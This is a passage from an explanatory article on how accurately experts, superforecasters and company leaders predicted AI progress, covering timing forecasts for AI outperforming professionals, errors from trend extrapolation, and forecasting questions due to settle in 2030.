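Most forecasters are closer to Kapoor and colleagues on timing. In spring 2026 the expert panel forecast when a commercial AI system would do better than nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed and, if so, expected them to agree by 2050. Superforecasters put the date at 2047. The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics, and its forecasts of the time horizon were nearly out of date when the survey closed. But the question about professional work covers every office profession, including all their open-ended work, so a wrong forecast about software tasks does not show that 2050 is too late.

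### Why fast progress did not make the dates accurate

AI runs on computers, has measurable results and improves fast. Fast improvement kept timing errors small in older computing forecasts. If performance doubles every 210 days, as METR's time horizon did for years, a forecaster who underestimates the required performance by a factor of 1,000 will be off by less than six years.

The researchers who expected a major mathematical result in 2054 were off by 28 years. At that rate of improvement, their error equals almost 50 doublings, a factor of hundreds of trillions. They could not have misjudged the requirement by that much while extending the trend, so they must have expected progress to slow or thought that solving an open problem required an ability the trend did not measure. Todd was also worried about the latter, and expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers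 and making new discoveries.

Forecasters who did use trends often extrapolated from the wrong period. Early in 2025, Todd could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or slow to the earlier rate. This uncertainty often led to forecasts halfway between the two rates, but the faster rate continued.

Forecasters can correct errors that are consistently in one direction, and Todd's forecasts improved after an adjustment at the end of 2025. But the right correction depends on the forecaster. The superforecasters of 2022 needed to expect more from AI, while the company leaders needed to add up to a year to their dates. A correction can also go out of date, because a forecaster who has learned to expect acceleration will be wrong if chips or electricity run short.

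Forecasters who are accurate over short periods may not be the most accurate over long ones. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions was almost unrelated to their views on long-term risks. The next large group of questions is due to be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.
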